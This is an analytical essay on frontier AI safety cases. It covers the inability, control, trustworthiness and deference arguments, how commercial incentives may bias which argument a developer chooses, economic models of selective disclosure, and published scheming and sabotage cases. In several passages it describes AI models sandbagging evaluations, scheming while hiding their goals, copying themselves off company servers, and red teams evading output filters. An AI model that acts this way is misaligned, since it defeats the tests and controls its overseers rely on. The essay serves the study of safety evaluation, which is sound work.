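# Commercial incentives and the choice of argument in AI developers' own safety cases

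## What is a safety case, and what does its author get to choose?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for decades for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and petrochemical installations. The British nuclear industry was the first to use them, in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The company that builds a model normally writes its safety case, and the method gives the company a lot of freedom over what to include.

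### Objective, argument, evidence and scope

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective states what "safe enough" means. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims which, if all true, imply that the system meets the objective. The evidence supports the smallest claims, and can include test results, expert judgements and records of how the company works. The scope fixes the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model, with which safeguards running, and for how long.

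Their example is an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use over the internet. The objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities it would need to cause such an event. The evidence includes test results and a report from an outside red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The scope allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and tooling, and for some further training. Once those allowances are used up, the developer has to write a new case.

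A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to overturn it. Good test results alone are not sufficient, because the developer must also explain why those results are enough.

Most of the difficulty is in that explanation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument about hacking as a tree of claims, built mainly with two moves. The first is decomposition, which argues that the model poses no hacking risk because it poses none by route A, none by route B, and so on. This needs a supporting claim that the list of routes is complete. The second is substitution, which argues that the model is bad at finding security flaws because it failed a test of finding them. This needs a supporting claim that the test resembles the real activity. The template also includes defeaters, which are specific doubts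 that would undermine a claim if left unanswered. One is that a hostile state may own better training data than the testers do, and could therefore get more out of the model.

### Why the developer holds the pen

Safety regulators used to tell firms which design rules to follow. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push firms to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Under goal-based regulation, the regulator instead sets a goal, and the firm chooses how to meet it and argues that it has done so. In nuclear power and rail, regulators must approve the argument before they grant a licence.

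Buhl and colleagues think frontier AI suits this approach because experts cannot yet say with confidence which precise rules would keep a model safe, and because developers know far more about their systems than any regulator does. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add a technical reason in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. An outsider can check an aircraft control system against the specification engineers designed it to meet, but nobody writes a line-by-line behavioural specification for a large language model, and its developer discovers what it can do after training it.

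Buhl and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to this arrangement. Reviewers must use judgement instead of checking compliance with a clear rule, so they might accept an inadequate case. Outsiders may struggle with documents that are long, technical and partly confidential. Regulators can narrow the developer's freedom by publishing guidance on acceptable arguments, and in regulated industries they typically set the objective as well. Frontier AI companies have largely set their own objectives, in company-wide policies called safety frameworks.

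### Four kinds of argument

The usual list of arguments comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which explains them with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber stands for the AI system and the theft for a catastrophe. One might give four reasons for not worrying about the diamond.

An inability argument is the claim that a model lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. For example, a developer might argue that a model could not help a terrorist make a bioweapon even with every restriction removed. Nobody can safely test that directly, so a red team works out how a terrorist might use the model and designs proxy tasks to stand in for the dangerous activity, such as a set of questions on bioweapon development. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on worked examples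 of the task. The developer must also argue that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people it imitates. Clymer and colleagues think the claim about the red team could be difficult to justify, partly because outsiders keep improving the software that people wrap around models.

A control argument is the claim that measures around a capable model, such as safeguards and monitoring, prevent the harm. For example, a chatbot could help a terrorist, but a filter reads its answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The developer assumes that some users, and perhaps the model itself, will try to cause harm, and then shows that a red team cannot get past the measures. The developer must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft, because a thief could run the model without the filter.

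In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that a capable model will behave as intended even where it could do harm. For example, an AI agent with access to a company's servers could copy itself elsewhere, but the developer argues that it won't because it has followed the rules across a wide range of tests. Good behavior in tests may not continue in use, however. Users may try harder to corrupt the model than testers did, a rare input may trigger harmful behavior, or the model may be behaving well while it waits for a better opportunity to do harm. Clymer and colleagues expected that ruling out this last possibility would take fundamental research advances.

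A deference argument is the claim that a system is safe because a credible AI adviser judges it to be safe. It is like the diamond's owner hiring a security firm and taking the manager's word that the diamond is secure. A developer might ask one AI system to assess another that is too complex for human staff to follow, and accept the verdict. The developer must first show that the adviser judges at least as reliably as human decision-makers and reports honestly, which requires a trustworthiness argument about the adviser.

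Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four types in this order as models grew more capable. In practice the types mix. For example, if a second model monitors the first for signs of misuse, the control argument depends on a trustworthiness argument about the second model.

### The author's five choices

The rest of the document supports the top-level claim. That claim can be a numerical limit, like the one-in-ten-million figure above, or a comparison, as when makers of self-driving cars commonly claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. It can also be indirect, for instance that the model falls short of a certain level of skill. Goemans and colleagues chose a claim in words ("no unacceptable cyber risk") because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. They admit that this wording leaves significant room for interpretation.

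The author then needs a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm and how. Goemans and colleagues build theirs from an actor, a method of attack and a target, for example a technically minded non-expert who looks for security flaws in critical national infrastructure. They advise developers to test at least the easiest threats, reasoning that a model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. If the author omits a threat, the safety case will contain no claim about it and no test for it, and the only safeguard for the conclusion is the side-claim that the list of threats is complete.

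The author also chooses the type of argument, and that choice determines which facts matter. Readers look at what the model can do in an inability argument, but mostly at the safeguards in a control argument.

For proxy tasks in hacking, developers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. These are easy to grade because the player either finds the string or does not. Whether a model that fails them would also fail at real hacking is harder to judge, and depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Thorough elicitation involves giving the model tools, fine-tuning it and reworking the prompts until further effort brings little improvement. Goemans and colleagues accept less elicitation when the assumed attacker is unsophisticated, so the choice of threat model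 also affects how hard the testers have to try. More advanced models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

The last choice is the threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a developer says it must act. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches "High" capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at both levels, and also during development for Critical models. Someone still has to turn these definitions into test scores. Goemans and colleagues suggest measuring how people at different skill levels perform on the same tasks using only internet search. They concede that volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation.

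### One model, three results

In this invented example, a developer gives a new model 100 capture-the-flag challenges, 40 easy, 40 medium and 20 hard. With ordinary tools, the model solves 36 easy challenges, 14 medium and no hard ones, for a total of 50. Non-experts with an internet search average 25, and cybersecurity apprentices average 60. The developer also uses a filter to block hacking requests, and its red team still gets useful help in 3 of 100 attempts.

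| Choice | Inability case | Control case | No case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The model does not raise a non-expert to apprentice level | Users cannot get serious hacking help from the model on the company's servers | The model poses no unacceptable hacking risk once anyone can download it |
| Threat model | A non-expert attacking critical infrastructure | A non-expert working through the company's service | Anyone, attacking anything, with a modified copy |
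| Argument type | Inability | Control | Inability tried; control unavailable |
| Proxy tasks | The 100 challenges, ordinary tools | 100 attempts to evade the filter | The 100 challenges, plus 15 points for better tools and fine-tuning |
| Threshold | Below 60 | No more than 5 evasions | Below 60 |
| Result | 50, so the claim stands | 3, so the claim stands | 65, so the claim fails |

The inability case is weak because the model scored only ten points below an apprentice, and better elicitation might close that gap. The tests also can't show whether a non-expert working with the model would do better than the model alone. The author could make the case look much stronger by changing the threat model to a state attacking hardened military systems and using only the 20 hard challenges, where the model scored zero. If the threat is instead petty criminals attacking poorly defended small businesses,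 the relevant score is 36 out of 40 and the inability claim fails.

In the control case, the author concedes that the model may be useful to attackers, so the hacking score hardly matters. The argument depends on the filter and on how the author counts its failures. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, a user who tries 50 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. A filter that passes when the author counts successful attempts would therefore fail when the author counts determined users who get through, unless the company bans them quickly.

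The third column describes a developer that wants to publish the weights. It cannot recall the copies afterwards, so it adds a margin for what other people will do to the model, which raises the score above the threshold. Users can remove the filter and retrain the model, so control and trustworthiness arguments both have little support. The developer should not release the model in this form, because a system is presumed unsafe until someone shows otherwise.

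These choices are not equally good. For example, the advice to test the easiest threats would rule out a case built only on the 20 hard challenges. But a reader can raise that objection only if they know about the other 80, and the author decides whether to report them.

### Sketches and documents that decide a release

Much of the published work on AI safety cases consists of sketches, which are draft or partial safety cases written to show what a full one would need. Goemans and colleagues' template, a reusable outline for others to fill in, is close to a sketch. It covers only hacking, names no actual model, leaves several side-claims as assumptions and leaves some defeaters unanswered. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, whose staff helped write the template, describes it as a proof of concept. In AISI's view, a full case would also have to cover matters such as the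 developer's safety culture and staff training.

Buhl and colleagues want developers to sketch the intended argument while they are still building the model, so that they can see which safeguards they will need and where evidence is missing. An unanswered defeater in a sketch is a topic for further research, but it becomes a reason to hold the model back if it remains in the safety case used to decide on release.

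A decision document covers one model in one setting, reports actual results, and goes to someone who can refuse approval. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. An internal group of safety leaders reviews both and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The framework does not call these reports safety cases, but they serve much the same purpose.

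Feakins and colleagues, from the older engineering tradition, object that AI researchers have concentrated on the moment of release. They point out that in aerospace, the safety case for an engine rests on design decisions made throughout its development, and the tests before release are one step among many. A developer that tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and writes up the result has left out most of what other industries would expect in a safety case. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the firm has already made.

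OpenAI has since moved part of the process earlier. In September 2026, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. They do not cover using the finished model inside the company or releasing it to the public.

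## Why might commercial pressure favour one kind of argument over another?

The four types of argument cost a developer very different amounts, and an inability argument is usually the cheapest. The developer needs skilled staff and computing time to design and run tests and make a serious effort at elicitation, but it doesn't have to change the product, so customers see no new refusals. The company can even publish the weights, because it claims that the model could not cause the harm even with every restriction removed.

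Some inability arguments do include promises. Nobody can test in advance for new kinds of cyberattack, so the template by Goemans and colleagues has the developer watch for them after release. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked out an illustrative version in which the developer detects a new type of attack and takes the model offline within seven days. They point out that anyone assessing this promise has to forecast whether executives would keep it, given the cost. But the promise costs very little on the day of release and becomes expensive only if something goes wrong.

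A developer that relies on a control argument bears the costs immediately. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 come from people seeking serious hacking help. A filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. On these invented numbers, the filter stops 950 dangerous requests a day and refuses about a million harmless ones. Many of the refused customers will be security professionals, whose questions closely resemble an attacker's. The developer can loosen the filter, but that lets more attackers through and weakens the safety case. The developer also has to pay for monitoring, guard the weights against theft and delay the release until its red team can no longer get past the safeguards. It can't release the model openly, and it loses any customers who won't let a supplier read their traffic.

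Some customers will pay for safeguards that protect them. A bank, for example, does not want strangers hijacking its chatbot. But a filter on bioweapon questions mostly protects people who are not the developer's customers.

A trustworthiness argument would be the most commercially attractive option if a developer could make it, because it would need no filter, lose no customers, and still work for very capable models. But the science is unsettled, and a company with a release date cannot schedule the fundamental advances that Clymer and colleagues thought the argument would need. Deference has the same problem, because the AI adviser must itself be trustworthy.

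A developer that cared only about money would argue that its models were incapable of serious harm for as long as anyone believed it, and then argue that its control measures would prevent such harm. But an honest developer would make the same switch as its models grew more capable, so the order of the arguments is weak evidence of a developer's motives.

### Three routes to bias

Commercial pressure can affect a safety case through the deliberate selection of arguments, which involves dishonesty. It can also do so without dishonesty, through motivated reasoning or through the research a company chose to fund years earlier.

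In deliberate selection, someone at the company sees evidence against the safety case and leaves it out, or picks a threat model because the product will survive it. The developer in the earlier hacking example would be doing this if it reported only the 20 hardest challenges. Because the people involved know what they are doing, fines, whistleblowers and compulsory records of every test can make deliberate selection riskier for them.

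Motivated reasoning is harder to catch because the author is sincere. Psychologists distinguish accuracy-oriented reasoning, where a person wants the right answer, from goal-oriented reasoning, where the person wants a particular answer. Barrett and colleagues worry that developers who write safety cases for their own systems will slip into goal-oriented reasoning and try to demonstrate safety instead of assessing it. In their main example, which concerns proxy tasks, an author who already believes that a model is bad at hacking may choose tasks that are less likely to reveal the capability. The model fails them, and the author honestly counts the failure as evidence. As a remedy, their checklist for authors includes noticing that the first task was particularly difficult and replacing it with an easier one.

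Small errors of this kind can change the verdict. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a hacking safety case with seven components, all of which had to be true, and calculated that the author must be 99.3% sure of each one to be 95% confident in the whole, assuming the components are independent. If the author should be only 95% sure of each component, confidence in the whole should be 0.95⁷, or about 70%. An author who slightly overstates confidence in each component can therefore make a 70% case look like a 95% case without making any claim that looks outrageous.

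Two of the defeaters in the template by Goemans and colleagues are relevant to commercial pressure: evaluators may bias their tasks under pressure, and developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. Barrett and colleagues put the probability that these doubts are justified at 66% and 67%. Those figures deserve very little weight because they came from a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing roles such as economist or futurist. The panel also barely distinguished between the doubts, rating seven of the eight between 62% and 73%. The method had done well on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, but no such answers exist for how evaluators behave under pressure. Barrett and colleagues also expected developers to remove most of these doubts with more work on the template.

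Outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it could launch inadvertently. A person involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the theory of confirmation bias well. One proposed solution is to let developers argue as one-sidedly as they like, as a defence lawyer does, and to appoint opponents to find flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. Its proponents expect the opposing biases to cancel out, at least to a substantial degree.

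The last source of bias is the research a company chooses to fund, long before anyone writes a safety case. A company has commercial reasons to build capability tests, because its engineers also need to know whether a new model is better than the old one, and to build filters, because misuse embarrasses it. It has weaker reasons to fund work that would mainly help to show that a product is unsafe. Whoever writes the safety case then chooses from the methods that exist, so the result can suit the product even if every judgement in it is honest.

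Outsiders then adopt the same methods. Barrett and colleagues, who wrote for an AI governance taskforce rather than a developer, chose an inability argument about hacking partly because a template already existed and partly because people understood hacking risks relatively well. If developers' research priorities have skewed the whole field, comparing developers with outsiders won't reveal it.

### When the developer designs the test

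A developer may gain from its choice of argument even when the regulator allows for its motives. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a similar case, in which a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge, who knows this, wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report the full outcome of the investigation honestly, but still gains by choosing what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order.

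An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent. She knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she is still right to convict by her own standard, because each incriminated defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent.

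The same arithmetic applies to a safety case. Suppose that 70% of models are safe and that a regulator approves a model only when it is at least 90% confident that the model is safe. The regulator stands for anyone who can refuse approval. It approves no models without a test, and 70% of them with a test that fully reveals whether a model is safe.

Now let the developer choose the test. The developer wants the most lenient test that the regulator will still accept, so every safe model should pass, together with some fraction *x* of the dangerous ones. The regulator's confidence after a pass is

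0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*x*)

and this equals 90% when *x* is about 26%. The regulator then approves about 78% of models, and one approved model in ten is dangerous. Nobody has lied, and the regulator's confidence is accurate. The developer has simply used up all the room for error that the regulator's rule allowed.

A stricter rule reduces what the developer can gain from a lenient test. If the regulator required 99% confidence, the developer could let through only about 2% of dangerous models, and approvals would fall to just under 71%. The gain also depends on the regulator having to either approve or reject a model outright. Suppose the regulator instead set the size of the permitted release in proportion to its confidence, and the developer's profit rose in proportion to that size. The developer would then gain nothing on average from a lenient test, because smaller releases after a failure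 would offset the larger ones after a pass.

No real developer can tune a test to let through exactly 26% of dangerous AI models, because nobody knows which models are dangerous. The theoretical model is still useful for showing the direction of the incentive. It also predicts that safety cases will tend to be only slightly more rigorous than approval requires, because any further rigour would reduce the number of approvals the developer gets.

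The model also treats the share of submitted models that are safe as fixed, although developers decide which models to submit. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) criticises classical statistical tests for ignoring the incentives of the companies taking them, which often gives non-compliant companies a reason to strategise. A firm that knows its model is dangerous, and has a 26% chance of passing, would profit on average by applying whenever approval is worth more than about four times the cost of the test. If such applications lowered the share of safe models from 70% to 60%, a pass on the same test would justify only 85% confidence.

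### When the developer hides some of the tests

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known. If the sender can do either, the regulator's confidence is no longer accurate.

Suppose a regulator starts out 70% confident that a model is safe and sets the bar at 90%. Safe models always pass a certain kind of test, and dangerous models pass 10% of the time. If the developer ran one test and the model passed, the regulator should be 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 96%, confident that the model is safe. But suppose the developer ran five independent tests of this kind and reported only one that the model passed. A dangerous model passes at least one of five with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so the regulator should be only 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.41), or about 85%, confident. Even with three tests, the figure would be just under 90%.

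The table applies each arrangement to 1,000 models, of which 700 are safe.

| What the regulator sees | Models approved | Dangerous models approved | Regulator's confidence after a pass | True confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fully revealing test | 700 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A test the developer designed to be lenient | 778 | 78 | 90% | 90% |
| One honest test with a 10% false-pass rate | 730 | 30 | 96% | 96% |
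| One pass picked from five such tests | 823 | 123 | 96% | 85% |
| All five results | 700 | Almost none | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The last two rows use the same five tests. If the developer reports every result, a single failure exposes a dangerous model, and the regulator makes almost no mistakes. The regulator does worse when the developer reports only a pass than it would with one test whose result was always reported.

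The example simplifies real testing in two ways. Safe models sometimes fail tests too, so one failure would rarely prove that a model is unsafe. Five real tests of the same model would also tend to give similar results, which reduces the benefit of picking among them.

But a developer has far more than five chances, because each change to the prompts, the tools or the scoring rule produces another version of the test. The person making the changes need not intend to conceal anything. An evaluator who checks for bugs whenever a model does alarmingly well, but accepts the result whenever it does badly, will produce the same kind of error while believing that each correction was justified.

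### What pushes the other way

If readers know that developers can hide bad results, they might treat every gap in a safety case as a bad sign. Two economists showed in 1981 that this suspicion can force a seller to reveal everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a box that might hold zero to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty, so a seller with any apples has a reason to label it. The buyer therefore learns how many apples there are, even though the seller has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again.

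In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result and applied it to regulated firms trying to influence a regulator. On this reasoning, a developer that omits its results on bioweapons should expect everyone to assume the worst, so it should publish them unless they are the worst possible.

The result depends on conditions that often don't hold in frontier AI. One is that the buyer can tell when something is missing. Milgrom says that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests studying the case where nobody can check how many pieces of information the seller has, but leaves it unexplored. The five hidden tests fit that case, because a regulator that doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can't tell that any are missing and so has no reason to be suspicious of a gap.

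The seller must also know the truth, and the buyer must know that the seller knows it. A developer that never tested its system for bioweapon risks can honestly say that it has no bad results. This gives it a reason not to test, unless readers treat a missing test as harshly as a bad result. The presumption that a system is unsafe is supposed to make readers do so.

Grossman further assumes that disclosure has little downside and that anyone can check it afterwards. Apples are easy to count, but a full account of how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack could help a real attacker. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold it, and readers cannot tell whether the developer did so for that reason or because silence was convenient.

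Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a certain number of facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer is not fooled, because he assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. But the buyer still learns less than if someone neutral had chosen the facts.

Finally, many readers in experiments are less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player held private information and chose whether to disclose it. These players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback on their guesses, many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence, and the players with the information predicted this accurately on average. Professional reviewers may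 well be warier than players in a laboratory game. But reviewers of AI safety cases also lack feedback, because if a catastrophe has a small chance of happening each year, a reviewer who approves a bad safety case will most likely never find out.

Reputation and repeated dealings face the same difficulty. As Klein and Leffler (1981) note in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, economists have long regarded reputations and brand names as private devices that make firms keep their word when no outside enforcer exists. A developer returns to the same regulators and customers with every new model, and could lose their trust for years if one deception were exposed. This deters it from hiding results that may leak. It does much less to deter it from using a test that is too hard, because an outsider who discovers this later will probably put it down to an honest mistake.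 Customers may also punish a developer for its model's refusals, which they notice straight away, rather than for a weak safety case, which they may never notice.

Liability can deter a developer from writing a misleading safety case even if readers can't tell that it is misleading. Grossman shows why a guarantee can inform buyers when a seller's description can't. Buyers cannot easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down. Bad cars break down more often, so a seller of bad cars loses money by guaranteeing them, and buyers learn to distrust anyone who offers less than a full guarantee. A developer that had to pay for every harm its model caused would similarly lose money by deceiving a regulator about a dangerous model.

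Liability gives a developer too little reason for caution when the harm would exceed what the company could pay. Suppose a developer expects to earn $2 billion from a model that has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a developer that had to pay in full would hold the model back. But if the developer has only $30 billion to lose, its expected payment is at most $1.5 billion, and it can expect to profit from releasing the model. Courts would also have to trace the harm to the model, which is much harder for a cyberattack that someone planned with a chatbot's help than for a car that won't start. Liability therefore best deters moderate harms that investigators can trace, while safety cases for frontier AI mostly concern catastrophes.

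### Four signs of bias

None of this shows that any developer's safety case is biased. A biased developer with a dangerous model will argue inability because that argument is cheap to make, but its safety case may look like one from an honest developer whose model really is weak. Telling them apart requires looking for things that a biased developer would do and an honest one mostly would not.

One sign of commercial pressure would be that developers argue differently from authors who have no stake in the answer. Medical researchers similarly compare manufacturer-funded drug trials with trials funded by others. For AI, the comparison works best when both authors assess the same model with the same access to it. Otherwise, an outsider may reach a gloomier conclusion simply because the developer knows more.

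Another sign of commercial pressure would be a developer that loses its inability argument after a bad test result and produces a control argument in time for the same release date, relying on safeguards it has barely tested. Switching arguments after a bad result is often right, because a model that turns out to be good at hacking does need safeguards. A developer could protect itself from suspicion by writing down, before the test, which result would make it abandon the argument and what it would do next.

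A developer might also leave awkward harms out of its safety case. Some omissions are sensible because a harm is remote or another document covers it. Commercial pressure is a more likely explanation if the omitted harms are the ones on which the product would do worst, or the ones that would cost most to prevent. For example, a developer might examine bioweapons in detail, where its model is weak, and leave out fraud, where its model is strong.

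The last sign is that mistakes tend to make the product look safer than it is. Careless authors should sometimes overstate the danger and sometimes understate it. If both were equally likely, nine or more errors in a set of ten would favour the product only about 1% of the time. However, it is difficult to collect the errors fairly. A reviewer whose job is to find reasons for refusing approval will search for claims that are too optimistic and pass over those that are too cautious, so even an honest author's known mistakes would seem to favour the product. The count is informative only if reviewers record both kinds of error.

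## Do developers' published arguments differ from those drafted by outsiders?

If commercial pressure pushes developers towards inability arguments, developers should use them more often than authors who have no model to sell. Ten published documents, four from developers and six from outsiders, allow a rough comparison. They do not show developers favouring inability arguments, but they do show a smaller difference between the groups in the doubts they admit to.

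Anthropic wrote two of the four developer documents. *Three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* (2024) drafts three safety arguments for a future model that might be able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic later spent six months on a pilot report about the risk of sabotage by a real model, Claude Opus 4 (Bowman, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, 2025). Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that its models could not scheme, meaning pursue their own goals while hiding them from the developer. The fourth document is OpenAI's set of training guidelines from September 2026.

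Two of the outsiders' documents date from 2024. Goemans and colleagues, who wrote the hacking template, work at AISI and at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) set out several arguments about scheming in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The other four documents appeared in 2025. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) considered a model that manipulates its developer's staff in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*. They work mainly at Meridian Impact, and some also hold posts at Cambridge. AISI worked on the remaining three: a control sketch written with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI systems; an example about safeguards against misuse, written with Redwood and others; and a sketch of a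 case around debate, a training method in which AI systems criticise each other's answers.

| Document | Date | Threat model | Argument type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | | | |
| Anthropic, three sketches | 2024 | A capable model sabotages its developer's work, tests or oversight | Control, trustworthiness |
| Anthropic, pilot sabotage report | 2025 | Claude Opus 4 causes catastrophic harm by one of nine routes | Mixed |
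| Google DeepMind, scheming case | 2025 | A model schemes against its developer | Inability |
| OpenAI, training guidelines | 2026 | A model misbehaves or escapes during training | Control, trustworthiness |
| **Outsiders** | | | |
| Goemans and colleagues | 2024 | A non-expert attacks critical infrastructure with a model's help | Inability |
| Balesni and colleagues | 2024 | A model schemes against its developer | Inability, control, with trustworthiness in support |
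| AISI and Redwood, control sketch | 2025 | An AI agent inside a company leaks sensitive data | Control |
| Redwood, AISI and others, misuse example | 2025 | People misuse an AI assistant | Control |
| AISI, debate sketch | 2025 | An AI research agent sabotages its company's research | Trustworthiness |
| Dassanayake and colleagues | 2025 | A model manipulates its developer's staff | Inability, control, trustworthiness |

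Three of the six outsider documents make inability arguments. Of the four developer documents, only DeepMind's clearly makes one, although Anthropic's pilot report also considered what the model could do. Only DeepMind's case and the outsiders' hacking template rely on inability alone.

Four documents are too few to rule out a preference, though. If each document had an even chance of resting on inability alone, at most one of the four would do so about 31% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that calculation suggests, because Anthropic wrote two of the four.

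The two groups also overlap. The hacking template, the Apollo paper and the manipulation framework list no developer among their authors' employers. But Anthropic thanks AISI for several rounds of feedback, which helped to structure its sketches and pointed out limitations. It also thanks five of the Apollo paper's sixteen authors by name, and two of the template's seven. Dassanayake and colleagues took their list of arguments from Clymer and colleagues, and Clymer also co-wrote the Apollo paper. DeepMind's case and the Apollo paper are the closest to a matched pair, since both concern scheming, but David Lindner co-wrote both, signing the Apollo paper as an independent researcher. Because the two groups share so much advice, similar arguments on both sides are weak evidence about the effect of commercial pressure.

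### The hacking template, step by step

Outsiders with no product to sell also start with inability arguments, so a developer does not need a commercial motive to do the same. Goemans and colleagues chose inability for their hacking template because it is the simplest and best understood argument, and they chose hacking because the near-term risk is relatively well established. Anthropic likewise thought lack of capability was probably "the cleanest argument" for the models of 2024. Dassanayake and colleagues, writing about manipulation a year later, expected that developers could still rely on inability for the systems of that time.

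The template begins with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. The developer splits this claim into separate safety cases for dangers such as hacking, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It must also show that the list covers every major danger and that several acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable total. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on assessments by third parties, including governments, to support both points.

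The hacking case then separates conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, from novel attacks. The developer can list and test for conventional attacks but can only watch for novel ones after release. For novel attacks, it also needs procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline in an emergency.

For conventional attacks, the developer picks its threat models. In the worked example, a non-expert attacks critical infrastructure, and the developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers may not know every relevant attack method because governments keep some secret for national security reasons. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities.

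The proxy tasks in the example are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, each with its own pass mark. The developer can support a pass mark with experts' estimates of how a given attacker would score and with experiments on real people. Even if the tasks are well chosen, the developer may miss something when combining the scores. For example, a model might fall below the pass mark on both sets and still greatly help someone who is already good at either finding flaws or exploiting them.

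The developer then decides whether to test people attempting the tasks with the model's help, the model working alone, or the model working with some human guidance. Experiments with people measure most directly whether the model makes a novice more dangerous, but they are expensive and hard to do well. Automated tests matter because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model, and that agent might do better than the attacker could by chatting with the model.

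A low score is convincing only if the elicitation was adequate, so Goemans and colleagues recommend documenting the elicitation and giving independent reviewers that record, along with transcripts of individual runs. They also recommend fine-tuning, which should make it harder for a model to hide what it can do. Fine-tuning can also fail, for instance if the training examples are poor. In 2024 they thought the models then available were very unlikely to underperform deliberately.

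A developer could follow all of these steps and still get the answer it wanted by picking tasks the model does badly on. As a remedy, Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders validate the choice of tasks or that developers follow an external standard. A completed case is not independent just because outsiders wrote the template, since the developer still fills in the threats, tasks and pass marks.

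### Several ways to argue that a model won't scheme

Balesni and colleagues express the choice between arguments as a multiplication:

P(scheming causes unacceptable harm) = P(model can scheme) × P(model will scheme, if it can) × P(harm follows, if it schemes)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three probabilities are 50%, 20% and 10%, which makes the overall risk 1%. A developer could bring that down to 0.1% by cutting any one of the three to a tenth of its value. It could show that the model has only a 5% chance of being able to scheme, because it lacks the necessary situational awareness or strategic reasoning. It could make a trustworthiness argument that a model able to scheme has only a 2% chance of doing so. Or it could show that scheming would lead to harm only 1% of the time, either because the model is too weak to do damage even when nobody tries to stop it (an inability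 argument) or because safeguards would stop it (a control argument).

The result is the same in each case, but the developer's work is very different. Balesni and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet produce well-calibrated figures, and use the formula mainly to organise the reasoning. They also think the science is too immature for trustworthiness to be a core argument. In their worked example, they try the two inability arguments first, then control, and add trustworthiness as support. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to follow roughly this order, and Balesni and colleagues follow it although they work outside the industry and have no release date to meet.

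### Anthropic's sketches begin where inability ends

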